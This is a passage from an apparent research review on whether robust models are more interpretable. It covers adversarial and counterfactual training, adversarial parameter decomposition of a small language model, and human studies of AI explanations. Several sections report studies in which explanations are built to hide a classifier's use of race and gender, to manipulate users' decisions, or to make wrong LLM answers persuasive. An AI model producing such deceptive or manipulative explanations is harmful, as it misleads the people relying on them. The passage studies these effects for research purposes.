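Some recent methods don't rely on robustness to bring interpretability with it, and train for both directly. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactual explanations while the network is still learning. For a lender, the search would start from a refused application and change it step by step until the network approves it. Their training objective is roughly

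errors on real cases + λ₁ × (gap between finished counterfactuals and real cases) + λ₂ × (errors on unfinished counterfactuals)

with a further penalty that keeps training stable. The second term makes a successful counterfactual resemble applicants who actually repaid. The third treats counterfactuals from partway through the search as attacks, which the network has to classify correctly.

The method also allows for features that people can't change. In a made-up loan example with debt and age, the search doesn't change age, and the trained model then depends less on it. Altmeyer and colleagues report that, across their experiments, counterfactuals became up to 90% less implausible, meaning closer to real cases of the target class. When some features had to stay fixed, the changes needed to get a different decision became 19% smaller on average. Robustness to attacks improved throughout.

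These results are useful for building models, but they are weak evidence that the two properties naturally occur together, because the objective rewards both. Plausibility is also a limited goal in lending, because an applicant who games the score by raising a credit limit may look just like someone who repaid.

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EGAT, a method for images. EGAT combines adversarial training with terms that require the network's heatmaps to stay stable under attack and to highlight regions that a reference mask marks as relevant. Chen and colleagues report accuracy under attack 37% higher than competing methods, with 16% more training time. They argue that ordinary adversarial training can leave a network relying on irrelevant background while its explanations look stable. When they removed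 parts of the objective one at a time, either robustness or explanation quality fell. This suggests that adversarial training alone does not reliably produce good explanations.

In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) work in the other direction, using explanations to improve robustness. They run LIME on an image classifier, flag pixels that look irrelevant, unstable or overly sensitive, and retrain the network to depend on them less. They report substantial gains in robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But they use another neural network to judge relevance, so the method brings the classifier closer to that network's explanations, which people may not find sensible.

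Their theoretical link between explanations and robustness is also weaker than it looks. They give a minimum size for any successful attack, calculated by leaving the flagged pixels out of the gradient. But their conditions still allow the network a small sensitivity to each flagged pixel, and these sensitivities can add up. Suppose an attacker can change every pixel value by the same small amount, 2,000 flagged values have a sensitivity of 0.01 each, and the sensitivities of all the others add up to 10. The flagged values raise the total to 30, so an attack a third of the stated minimum size could succeed.

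### Counterfactuals from robust networks

A cleaner test is to make networks robust without rewarding good explanations, then examine the explanations they yield. Senthilkumar (2024) did this in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, using images of handwritten digits and a table of Californian housing data. For each dataset, Senthilkumar trained one network normally and three to be robust against attacks of increasing strength, then measured how far their counterfactuals were from real cases of the target class.

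The thesis uses two kinds of counterfactual. The first changes the input only until the network's answer changes, as in the advice "£15,000 more income would have been enough". The second keeps changing the input until it reaches what the network treats as a typical member of the new class. The table shows results for the standard network and the weakest and strongest robust ones. Lower implausibility is better. The two datasets use different measures of distance, so their values aren't comparable.

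| Data and training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD attack | Implausibility, just past the boundary | Implausibility, typical member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| Digits, weak attack | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| Digits, strong attack | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, standard | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| Housing, weak attack | 84.0% | 35.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
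| Housing, strong attack | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

For digits, robust training improved both kinds of counterfactual. For housing, it improved the first kind by up to 29% but made the second up to 22% worse (with the medium-strength attack, not shown in the table). The strongest training also lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points for the housing network and 1.2 for the digits network. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the typical case the housing network learned away from the real data.

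The digits results also show that a network's explanations can improve substantially while it remains vulnerable to attack. The network trained against the weak attack still failed on almost 94% of the attacked test pictures, yet its typical counterfactuals improved about three-quarters as much as they did under the strongest training. It would presumably resist smaller attacks better.

The networks were very small, with ten hidden neurons for the housing data, and the thesis covers only one design for each dataset. It also measures plausibility as a distance, and nobody tested whether the counterfactuals helped people.

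### Why credit tables may behave differently

The idea that robust models are easier to interpret fits images well, because people overlook tiny changes to pixels, and a network that learns to ignore them becomes more like human vision. Cresswell warns that in other kinds of data, robust features do not match patterns people can perceive in this way, and adversarial training can then make explanations less faithful. His examples are text and audio, but there is a similar reason for doubt about tables, because people have no natural sense of which small changes to a credit file should not matter.

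Etmann and colleagues' alignment score also makes little sense for tabular data. The refused applicant from the opening section has an income of 30, card usage of 60 and one late payment, and the made-up formula's gradient is 1, −0.5 and −15. The alignment is 1.0, while the maximum, for a gradient pointing in the same direction as the application, is 67. By this measure the formula is almost completely uninterpretable, although anyone can work through it in seconds.

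In tabular data, a small numerical change can mean a lot. If the attack used in training can move each feature by one standard deviation, and the number of late payments has a standard deviation of one, the network learns to give the same answer whether or not someone has missed a payment. Robust image classifiers can have a similar problem. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe one that has to give two pictures the same label, even though people can easily see the difference between them and that difference changes the correct label.

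The third step of adversarial training keeps the original label, which may be wrong for an applicant who has paid off debt. A network that ignores a 30-point fall in card usage would keep refusing both that applicant and one who had only obtained a higher limit. This would stop applicants from gaming the score by raising their limits, but it would also block a possible route to recourse for those who pay off debt.

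In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested robustness on loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender. They attacked logistic regression and two kinds of neural network in four ways, changing only features that applicants can alter. Adversarial training greatly improved resistance to the attack used in training. The benefit carried over well between gradient-based attacks, but poorly to salt-and-pepper noise, which corrupts values without using the gradient. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and preserved performance on clean data. Adversarial training on tabular data therefore doesn't always cause the large loss of accuracy seen in the housing experiment.

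The research question was about predictions, and improving those does not necessarily improve explanations. In logistic regression, for example, adversarial training changes the weights, but unless it drives some of them to zero, a loan officer using the model has just as many to read as before.

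## A language model decomposition trained against an adversary

Adversarial training protects a model against changes to its inputs. An adversary can also attack an explanation of a model, by removing the parts it treats as irrelevant and checking whether the model still behaves the same. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq and seven co-authors, mostly at the AI company Goodfire and the research programme MATS, presents a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which makes this attack part of the search for an explanation.

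### Splitting the weights into parts

The researchers tested VPD on a small language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. It predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or a piece of one. They decomposed 24 of its weight matrices, the grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. VPD writes each matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how strongly its input points along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. If the input is at right angles to v, the part does nothing. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which lets VPD separate computations that the model stores in superposition. About 10,000 parts ended up in use, and many have a recognisable function, such as responding to the word "it" or to the first character of an emoticon.

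A second network estimates how necessary each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model whose weights encode the fact that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt that doesn't need this fact, it should be possible to remove it without harming the prediction. If a part has importance g, the test multiplies it by

g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole, a part with an importance of 0 can disappear completely, and a part with an importance of 0.6 can lose at most 40% of its strength. On average, 205 parts per token had an importance above 0.

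Training aims for four properties:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Faithful to the parameters | The parts add up to the original weights |
| Minimal | As few parts as possible are needed for any one input |
| Faithful to the mechanism | The needed parts give the right output, whichever other parts stay in |
| Simple | Each part contains as little machinery as possible |

The adversary tests faithfulness to the mechanism. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced VPD's direct predecessor, which chose each r at random. VPD also uses random values, but adds an adversary, a program that searches for the values of r that most change the model's predictions. The search is a form of projected gradient descent, like the attacks on pictures, but it adjusts the strength of the parts instead of the pixels. Training then changes the parts and their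 importance scores so that the attack changes the predictions less.

The combination of parts removed matters because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score of the word "her" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unneeded parts at once could label both as unneeded. An adversary can remove just one of them and shift the score by 5.

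### A lookup table that reproduces every output

The main argument for testing every combination is that a decomposition can reproduce all of a model's outputs and still explain nothing. For each input, someone could make up one part that gives the right output by itself and label it as needed for that input only. They could then add a leftover part, labeled as never needed, to make the parts sum to the original weights. This would be a lookup table, and they could build it without looking at how the model works.

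A hypothetical model computes 2a + 3b, so its weights are (2, 3). The first input, a = 1 and b = 0, gives 2. The second, a = 0 and b = 1, gives 3. A genuine decomposition has the parts (2, 0) and (0, 3). A lookup table might have (2, 5) for the first input, (4, 3) for the second, and a leftover of (−4, −5) that makes the parts sum to (2, 3).

| Parts left in | First input (correct: 2) | Second input (correct: 3) |
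|---|---|---|
| Honest: only the needed part | 2 | 3 |
| Honest: both parts | 2 | 3 |
| Lookup table: only the needed part | 2 | 3 |
| Lookup table: everything, including the leftover | 2 | 3 |
| Lookup table: both parts without the leftover | 6 | 8 |

The lookup table gives the right output with only the needed part or with all of its parts. It fails when the part for the other input is kept and the leftover is removed, which VPD's rule allows because neither is supposed to matter.

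The same rule lets explanations of single inputs be combined. If one set of parts explains the first input and another explains the second, any part found only in the second set is unneeded for the first input, so leaving it in must not make the first output wrong. The same holds in reverse, so the two sets together give the right output for both inputs. In the made-up model, the two honest parts together also predict the correct output of 5 when a and b are both 1, whereas the two lookup parts give 14. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* proposes building up in this way from single prompts to behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole model.

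However, this argument doesn't show that the test needs an adversary, because random removal would also expose the lookup table. On the first input, random values of r for the other two parts would typically put the output off by about 1.6. Evidence from real models is similar. When the researchers gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of available parts, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (counted differently from the 10,000 above) and did not split them into ever narrower ones. They report the same pattern for the predecessor, which had no adversary.

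### What the adversary found

The tests support training with an adversary, because without one an attack could find ways to remove parts that made the decomposed model's predictions worse than random guessing. The researchers also used the parts to explain individual predictions, and compared the results with and without an adversary.

In one case, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". The researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that would still predict "her". When the search used neither an adversary nor random removal, it found six parts in two pathways. One pathway carries information about gender forward from "princess", and the other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. These six parts alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's 0.586. They also work when "lady" replaces "princess".

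When an adversary controlled the supposedly unneeded parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that used random removal found 14 parts, which did just as badly under attack. A search that used the adversary kept 150 parts, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The researchers think the six parts are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress the pathways that favour other words.

An attack on a decomposition can create situations that never arise in the model, so it helps to compare the results with the original model, as the researchers did in a second case. The model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". Removing the parts that carry the output of one attention layer at that position cuts this to 0.015 in the original model. The researchers made the same cut in their explanation, which had 158 parts. The probability fell to 0.021 with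 the adversary at work, but stayed at about 1 with only the needed parts active, which would suggest that the layer didn't matter. At least in this case, the adversarial test was the better guide to what the model relies on. The researchers suspect that many published methods for finding the relevant part of a network have the same flaw as the non-adversarial test, because they don't use an adversary either.

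The robust explanations are also much harder to read. Six parts in two pathways are easy to follow, but the researchers trace only the main routes through the 150 parts and do not try to explain the rest. Robustness reduced interpretability here if interpretability means how easily a person can grasp an explanation. But if an explanation must also be true of the model, the six parts were never a complete one, although they do show the main pathways.

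### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders, which are simpler networks trained to imitate a model's layers. When they trained each method in its usual way, VPD reproduced the model's predictions more accurately for a given number of active parts. But VPD learns to copy the model's final output, which transcoders usually don't. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, some did better than VPD. In one of these tests, the transcoders raised the model's prediction error by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

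Those transcoders were trained on the original model's clean activations. When each one instead received the imperfect output of the replacements before it, the error rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's error rose by 0.32 to 0.42 under every arrangement. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't depend on one particular test, but the adversary may not be the only reason. VPD's parts come from the model's own weights and pass through the same architecture, while a transcoder is a different function.

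VPD's results vary more across random seeds than those of ordinary single-layer transcoders. When the researchers repeated VPD with different seeds, the directions in its closest-matching parts had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical. The transcoders scored 0.81. An explanation can therefore withstand removals fairly well and still differ from one run to the next.

### Failure under a stronger attack

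VPD's own robustness is limited. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far an attack moved the model's predictions. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Optimisation steps in the attack | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model gave the next token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model gave it 44%. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the divergence is much higher than that.

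Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts matter a great deal. But the argument for combining explanations mainly requires that the parts needed for other inputs can stay in, not that every combination is harmless. The researchers suggest concentrating future attacks on combinations of those parts. They do not know whether the current decomposition is robust enough for building up an explanation of the whole model.

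### How much robustness is too much?

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does not aim for complete robustness, because an unrestricted adversary would reject some explanations that seem valid. The paper's example is a model with circuits in superposition, where the circuits not in use still add a little interference.

Suppose 400 unused circuits each change the score of the right answer by 0.05, half of them upwards and half downwards, so that the changes cancel out. If the test weakens the circuits at random, the score typically moves by about 0.3. But an adversary can remove all the circuits that push the score up and keep those that push it down, which lowers the score by 200 × 0.05 = 10. That is enough to overturn a lead of 3 for the right answer, which random weakening would almost never do. To withstand the attack, an explanation would have to label at least 141 of the unused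 circuits as needed, which would turn a short and nearly accurate description into a long one.

In evaluation, the adversary has to use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't tailor them to a single one. In the made-up example, a second text would have a different pattern of upward and downward pushes, so the removals that lowered the first text's score by 10 points would typically move the second's by only about 0.5. Removals that do damage across many texts are more likely to reveal a real flaw. The divergences in the table come from this restricted adversary, using batches of 128 texts, so interference peculiar to one text probably doesn't explain the failure at 320 steps.

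The researchers have no general rule for how much robustness to require. They suggest asking which parts people will want to remove, and on what data. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, needs to know that removing the biology parts won't affect unrelated prompts. It matters much less whether removing some finely tuned combination of thousands of parts would affect them. This is close to treating robustness as a precondition, since the amount required depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation. The researchers also concede that the supposedly unused circuits are slightly involved, so an explanation that leaves them out is mostly but not completely faithful.

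### An adversary who isn't a loan applicant

An applicant who raises a credit limit to get a loan changes the model's input. VPD's adversary instead changes the model's weights, and only the parts labelled as unneeded in the explanation. The researchers use it to find mistakes in their own explanation, not to get a particular prediction.

A credit model could therefore be easy to game even if its decomposition passed every such test. γ would not measure the decomposition's robustness, because it concerns the errors of whoever receives the explanation. VPD's adversary is closer to the verifiers that check whether a decision stays the same under every permitted change to the features an explanation leaves out, but the adversary searches for failures and cannot prove that there are none.

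### Related and later work

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do provide proofs for small image models. They look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components that reproduces its behaviour, and require it to keep working when the remaining components take any values within a set range. The range includes only values that those components can produce on some permitted input. This is one principled way to limit an adversary, although someone still has to choose the permitted inputs. Hadad and colleagues report that even tiny changes can break circuits found by the usual sampling methods, which supports the VPD researchers' suspicion about other work.

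VPD did less well in a test on larger language models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared it with their own method, ASPD, which ties each part of a weight matrix to a pattern in the model's internal activity. They showed a language model, acting as judge, four texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 62% of the time for ASPD's parts but only 20% of the time for VPD's, no better than chance. On the original 67-million-parameter model, VPD had done about as well as ordinary transcoders on a similar test, once the researchers ignored importance scores below 0.1.

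Cao and colleagues also tried adding VPD's removal tests to ASPD but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. This suggests that withstanding removal is not what makes a part readable. But they decomposed only one matrix in each model, and VPD needs careful tuning, so its poor result may partly reflect the settings they used.

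## Studies with human users

Cao and colleagues asked a language model whether the parts of a network made sense. Studies with people can measure at least three outcomes: whether participants understand a model well enough to predict what it will do, whether they trust it, and whether they make good decisions with its help. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) notes, in discussing earlier evaluations, that these outcomes are related but not interchangeable. For example, a loan officer may trust a score without being able to predict it, or predict it perfectly and still make bad lending decisions.

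### Predicting the model in the FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO ran a public competition for accurate and explainable credit models, using the home-equity data on which Chen and colleagues trained theirs. A team from IBM won. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) describes the scoring, based on a presentation by FICO. Data scientists who knew the field saw each entry's explanations but not its predictions, and had to work out what the model had predicted. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and the time they took for 30%. FICO's announcement lists the same two criteria without the weights, and FICO did not disclose the scores.

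These weights favor short explanations. If accuracy and speed are each scored from 0 to 1, an explanation that gives 90% accuracy and a speed of 0.5 scores 0.78, while a quicker one with 82% accuracy and a speed of 0.8 scores 0.81. IBM's winning model had two rules with three conditions each and predicted repayment correctly 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind.

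Asking users to predict a model's output tests their understanding, and they can't pass just by liking an explanation. But some explanations reveal the output. The refused applicant's additive attribution in the opening section was +30, −30 and −15, so users could get the score of −15 just by adding. In a stricter test, users would predict the output for new applicants without seeing explanations for them.

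The score does not measure resistance to manipulation, and including gamed applications would not have changed that. Data scientists had to predict the model's output, not whether the borrower repaid, so one who correctly predicted approval for someone who had raised a credit limit would have earned full marks. Erratic explanations might have lowered an entry's score by confusing the data scientists. But the entries differed in many other ways, as did the rule formats in the 47-student comparison that Dhurandhar and colleagues scored, so neither test can isolate the effect of stability.

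FICO's own experts also evaluated Chen and colleagues' entry and gave it a separate Recognition Award. The entry showed the full calculation of a larger model in an interactive display, with similar past cases and short summaries for each decision. The experts thus recognised a more complete explanation than the very short rule favoured by the scored test. Chen and colleagues reasonably take the award as a sign that lenders would find their system useful, but it isn't evidence that the system helps anyone detect gaming.

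FICO also wanted models that ordinary consumers could understand, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*, an article about the two undergraduates whose team came second. However, only data scientists took the scored test.

### Explanations designed to win trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied whether an explanation could be designed to win undeserved trust in a model. They wrote a bail classifier as a set of readable rules, some of which used race and gender. They then used a program to find a second set of rules that made similar predictions without mentioning race or gender and included factors users would expect, such as prior jail time. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when shown the substitute rules than when shown the real ones.

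The trick works when other features can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a substitute of this kind exists if

L + 2R + A ≤ the disagreement that the user will tolerate

L is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the classifier. R is how often the best model without the forbidden features disagrees with the classifier, and A is the extra disagreement from also keeping those features out of the explanation. If these are 3%, 2% and 1%, the total is 8%, so the trick would work on someone who tolerates 10% disagreement.

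Readability helped the experts who read the real rules, most of whom saw the problem. Those who read the substitute couldn't have seen it, however well they understood those rules. This supports making faithfulness a requirement and shows why matching predictions aren't enough to establish it. The result doesn't show whether a more stable explanation would have helped, since the substitute rules were the same for every defendant.

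### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

More recent studies have looked at explanations that language models write. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 participants 40 questions each from MMLU, a standard set of exam-style questions. Every question came with an AI's answer and an explanation of two to five sentences. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The explanations varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Some cited statistics, for example, and others flattered the reader. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating.

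The explanation was the reason for the trust rating in about 65% of cases. Among these ratings, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.253). Fan and colleagues conclude that persuasive explanations keep trust nearly as high as correct ones do.

That conclusion depends on excluding ratings that participants attributed to their own knowledge, which is probably the reason someone who spots a mistake would give. In those excluded ratings, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher, which is still a small gap on a seven-point scale.

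The effect was strongest on medium and hard questions, and in medicine and business:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, all subjects | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

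On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers 0.2 points more than right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to an explanation when they can't check it. That would explain why the two ratings were close, but not why people trusted the wrong answers more. Perhaps some of the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones.

Neutral explanations with citations or statistics were the most persuasive. In the top-ranked combination, which also used visual emphasis, participants trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than right ones. But the roughly 6,150 ratings of wrong answers were spread over 126 combinations, or about 49 each, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Most of the analyses also treat each participant's 40 ratings as independent, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are.

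The study had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show how much of the trust came from the explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did include one. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Without links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (People agreed with many wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

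Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory responses and 83.3% of the consistent ones, so their accuracy was 30.3% rather than 16.7%. The contradictions arose by chance and involved only three questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that training an AI to remove contradictions without correcting its answers could deprive users of a useful warning.

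Both studies concern arguments for an answer, not accounts of how a model reached it, so a reader could find such an argument clear and still learn nothing about the model. Kim and colleagues stress this difference, but nine of the 16 people in their preliminary interviews thought ChatGPT's responses explained, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers.

People who are unsure of themselves may be the easiest to mislead. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that participants who thought they might be able to solve a problem if they had more time seemed especially likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short explanation.

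### Manipulation that user ratings miss

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, measured decisions as well as trust, and changed the AI's explanations while keeping its predictions the same. The four tasks were guessing whether someone earns over $50,000, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, detecting bias in text, and detecting toxic content in text. They first recorded how 272 people responded to real and altered feature attributions, then trained a small neural network to predict those responses.

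A program then started from random attributions and adjusted them until the network predicted that a person would make the decision the researchers wanted. In the income task, the program pushed people to guess high incomes for men and low ones for women. The attributions had to sum to a total that agreed with the AI's prediction, but the program used no other information about how the AI worked.

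In the comparison, 913 participants saw either manipulated attributions or ordinary ones from SHAP or LIME. Li and Yin measured fairness by how much people's error rates differed between groups, such as how often they wrongly guessed a high income for men and for women. The manipulated attributions made decisions significantly less fair on at least one such measure in three of the four tasks. The evidence was weaker in the toxicity task (p < 0.1).

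Participants rated the manipulated attributions about as highly as the real ones for transparency, usefulness and comprehensibility, and trusted the AI about as much, even though the manipulated attributions contained almost no information about the model. With roughly 60 to 90 people per group in each task, the study could have missed small differences, but participants evidently did not see anything badly wrong with the manipulated explanations.

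Li and Yin also used the program to improve people's decisions, with attributions that encouraged them to follow the AI when it was probably right and reject its advice when it was probably wrong. These attributions significantly improved accuracy in three of the four tasks compared with SHAP and LIME. They would have a better δ by Dhurandhar and colleagues' standard, although they contained no more information about how the AI worked than the harmful ones did.

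The FICO test might have missed this manipulation too. Because the attributions had to agree with the AI's prediction, data scientists could have predicted the output correctly by adding them up. The stricter test, on new cases without explanations, would be more likely to expose the problem.

### Explanations that change when predictions do not

Only *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) comes close to isolating the stability of explanations. Participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, or whether borrowers would default, with advice from an AI that highlighted the two features that mattered most to its prediction. Halfway through, the researchers announced that they had updated the AI. Everyone then received the same predictions for the same cases, but how much the new explanations differed from the old model's varied by group. In the mushroom task, the three groups saw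 an average of 100%, 60% and 10% of the features the old model would have highlighted.

Participants noticed the changes, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that participants became more or less willing to follow the AI's advice. In the loan task, where participants had some idea of what to expect, their stated trust and satisfaction depended on whether the new explanations fit their existing beliefs better or worse than the old ones. A new explanation could therefore raise trust if it sounded more sensible than the old one.

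This is some evidence that people care more about plausibility than stability. But the announced update gave them an innocent reason for the change, and the AI changed over time rather than treating two similar borrowers differently on the same day. Wang and Yin also tested understanding only before the update, with three questions about how the AI would classify certain cases, to check whether people had learned the old model's patterns. We therefore don't know whether the changed explanations left people with a worse understanding of the new model.

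### What the three answers still need

The studies measured these outcomes:

| Study | Understanding of the model | Trust | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO challenge | Tested | No | No |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | No | Yes | No |
| Fan and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | No | Confidence and ratings of the response | Yes |
| Li and Yin | Rated, not tested | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and Yin | Tested before the change only | Yes | Agreement with the AI |

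None of these studies isolates the effect of robust explanations on understanding, which is the evidence most needed to show that robustness is a component of interpretability. The view that robustness is a precondition for interpretability has more support, because Li and Yin found that people decided less fairly when someone with a motive controlled the explanations. But the manipulated attributions were also unfaithful, and that alone might account for the harm. Wang and Yin found no clear effect on reliance, which only weakly supports the view that robustness and interpretability are separate, since people can follow advice without understanding where it comes from.

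A better experiment would vary stability while keeping every explanation true. This is possible when a refusal has two correct explanations, as the made-up lender's did: income with late payments, or card usage with late payments. Researchers could take many applicants for whom both explanations hold and show them to three groups of participants:

- One group sees the same explanation for similar applicants, and a different one only for applicants who are clearly unlike them.
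- For another group, a coin toss chooses the explanation, so near-identical applicants often receive different ones. Over the whole set, both groups see each explanation equally often.
- For the remaining group, an opponent chooses whichever true explanation is likelier to lead to a bad lending decision.

All participants would then predict the model's decisions for new applicants without seeing explanations, rate their trust in the model, and judge which applicants would repay. If the group with stable explanations predicted the model better than the coin-toss group, that would support counting robustness as a component of interpretability. If those two groups did equally well and the opponent's group made worse lending decisions, robustness would look more like a precondition for relying on an explanation. If all three groups did equally well on every measure, that would support treating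 robustness as a separate property.

The experiment need not be large. If participants' prediction scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, about 90 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between two groups. The result could also count against the component answer, because someone who sees two near-identical applicants refused for different reasons might realise that both reasons matter, and so understand the model better than someone whose explanations never varied between similar cases.
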